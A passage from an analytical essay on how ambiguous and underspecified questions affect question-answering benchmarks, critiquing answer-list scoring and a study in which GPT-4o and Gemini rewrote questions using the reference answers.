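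Systematic labeling errors can also raise a score. A detector that has learned AmbigNQ's treatment of new television seasons gets credit for reproducing a rule in the annotators' instructions, and could score higher than would be possible if the errors were random.

For answer lists, the main danger is a correct answer that isn't in the references. Here are the answers-only scores for the question about computer chips, first with AmbigNQ's list and then with a complete one:

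| System's answer | AmbigNQ's list (1962) | Complete list (1962 and 1974) |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1974 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1962 and 1974 | 0.67 | 1 |

When the answer list includes only one of a question's two readings, a system that finds both loses a third of its score, while a system that answers the listed one without mentioning the other gets full marks.

The average effect is harder to determine. If the counts in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* are complete, a perfect system would lose at most about four points to wrong or outdated answers and roughly one more to missing ones. But seven of the 25 rejected predictions that Shao and Huang checked were valid answers missing from the lists. The jump in precision on AmbigQA-HQ also suggests that missing answers affect more than one in thirty questions. The low count of missing answers is probably another sign that QuireQA's annotators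 mostly checked the answers already listed.

### Underspecified questions in ordinary benchmarks

Benchmarks that assume one answer per question can also contain underspecified questions that nobody has labelled. Huang and colleagues ran their classifier on 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and on all 824 questions in FRAMES. HotpotQA questions combine facts from several pages, and FRAMES questions are harder ones of the same kind. The classifier classed between 15.9% (TriviaQA) and 53.4% (FRAMES) of the questions as underspecified. On every dataset, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly worse on these questions than on the rest.

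That alone doesn't show that missing detail caused the errors, because the underspecified questions might also be about more obscure facts. The rewriting experiment, in which the rewriter saw the reference answers, was meant to rule this out, and it covered all four datasets. Each cell gives the score before and after rewriting. The F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer, and the judge is a language model that rates whether the answer is correct:

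| Dataset | GPT-4o, F1 | GPT-4o, judge | Gemini, F1 | Gemini, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 → 57.3 | 58.0 → 73.4 | 38.8 → 50.0 | 54.9 → 68.1 |
| HotpotQA | 34.6 → 51.8 | 42.2 → 61.3 | 41.2 → 50.6 | 45.3 → 60.5 |
| TriviaQA | 75.8 → 83.6 | 84.3 → 92.8 | 76.0 → 74.4 | 84.3 → 87.6 |
| FRAMES | 24.4 → 41.6 | 27.2 → 51.5 | 37.1 → 46.5 | 42.0 → 54.6 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that many apparent failures come from unclear questions rather than the models. The gains are large, but there are good reasons to doubt how much of them comes from removing underspecification.

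The classifier makes many mistakes. It was right on 71% of its main test set and 77% of a smaller set that an expert had checked. The 77% is less impressive than it looks, because Llama 3.2 3B scored 71% on the checked set and seems to have given nearly every question the same label. The checked set must therefore contain far more questions of one kind than of the other.

The shares of 16 to 53% are also hard to correct for these mistakes. If the classifier wrongly flagged 29% of the clear questions in every dataset, it would flag at least about 29% of any benchmark, but it flagged only 16% of TriviaQA. Its error rate must therefore differ between datasets, and nobody has measured it on these four.

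Some of the questions the classifier flagged have a problem other than ambiguity. One HotpotQA question asks for the code name of the landing barge that provided hot meals to the crew, and the reference answer is "Operation Neptune". That was the naval part of the Normandy landings, so the reference answer is almost certainly wrong. A FRAMES question asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. The classifier flagged it because historians dispute the father's cause of death, but the question has only one reading.

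Rewriting a question can hide an error in its reference answer. The rewriter was told to make sure the reference answer fit the new question "without dispute". If that answer is wrong, the rewriter has to change the question until the wrong answer fits. The score then rises even though the rewrite removed no ambiguity.

The results are also consistent with the rewriter giving hints. GPT-4o, which answered Gemini's rewrites, gained more than Gemini on every dataset, so Gemini's rewrites may have given more away. TriviaQA is the closest to a control because its quiz questions are detailed. Its gains in points are smaller, but it also had less room for improvement. By the judge's scores, rewriting removed 54% of GPT-4o's remaining errors on TriviaQA and only 37% on Natural Questions, the opposite of what one would expect if missing detail were the main cause. A stronger control would be to rewrite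 the questions that the classifier labeled clear, with the same access to the answers. If scores rose as much on those, hints would be the better explanation.
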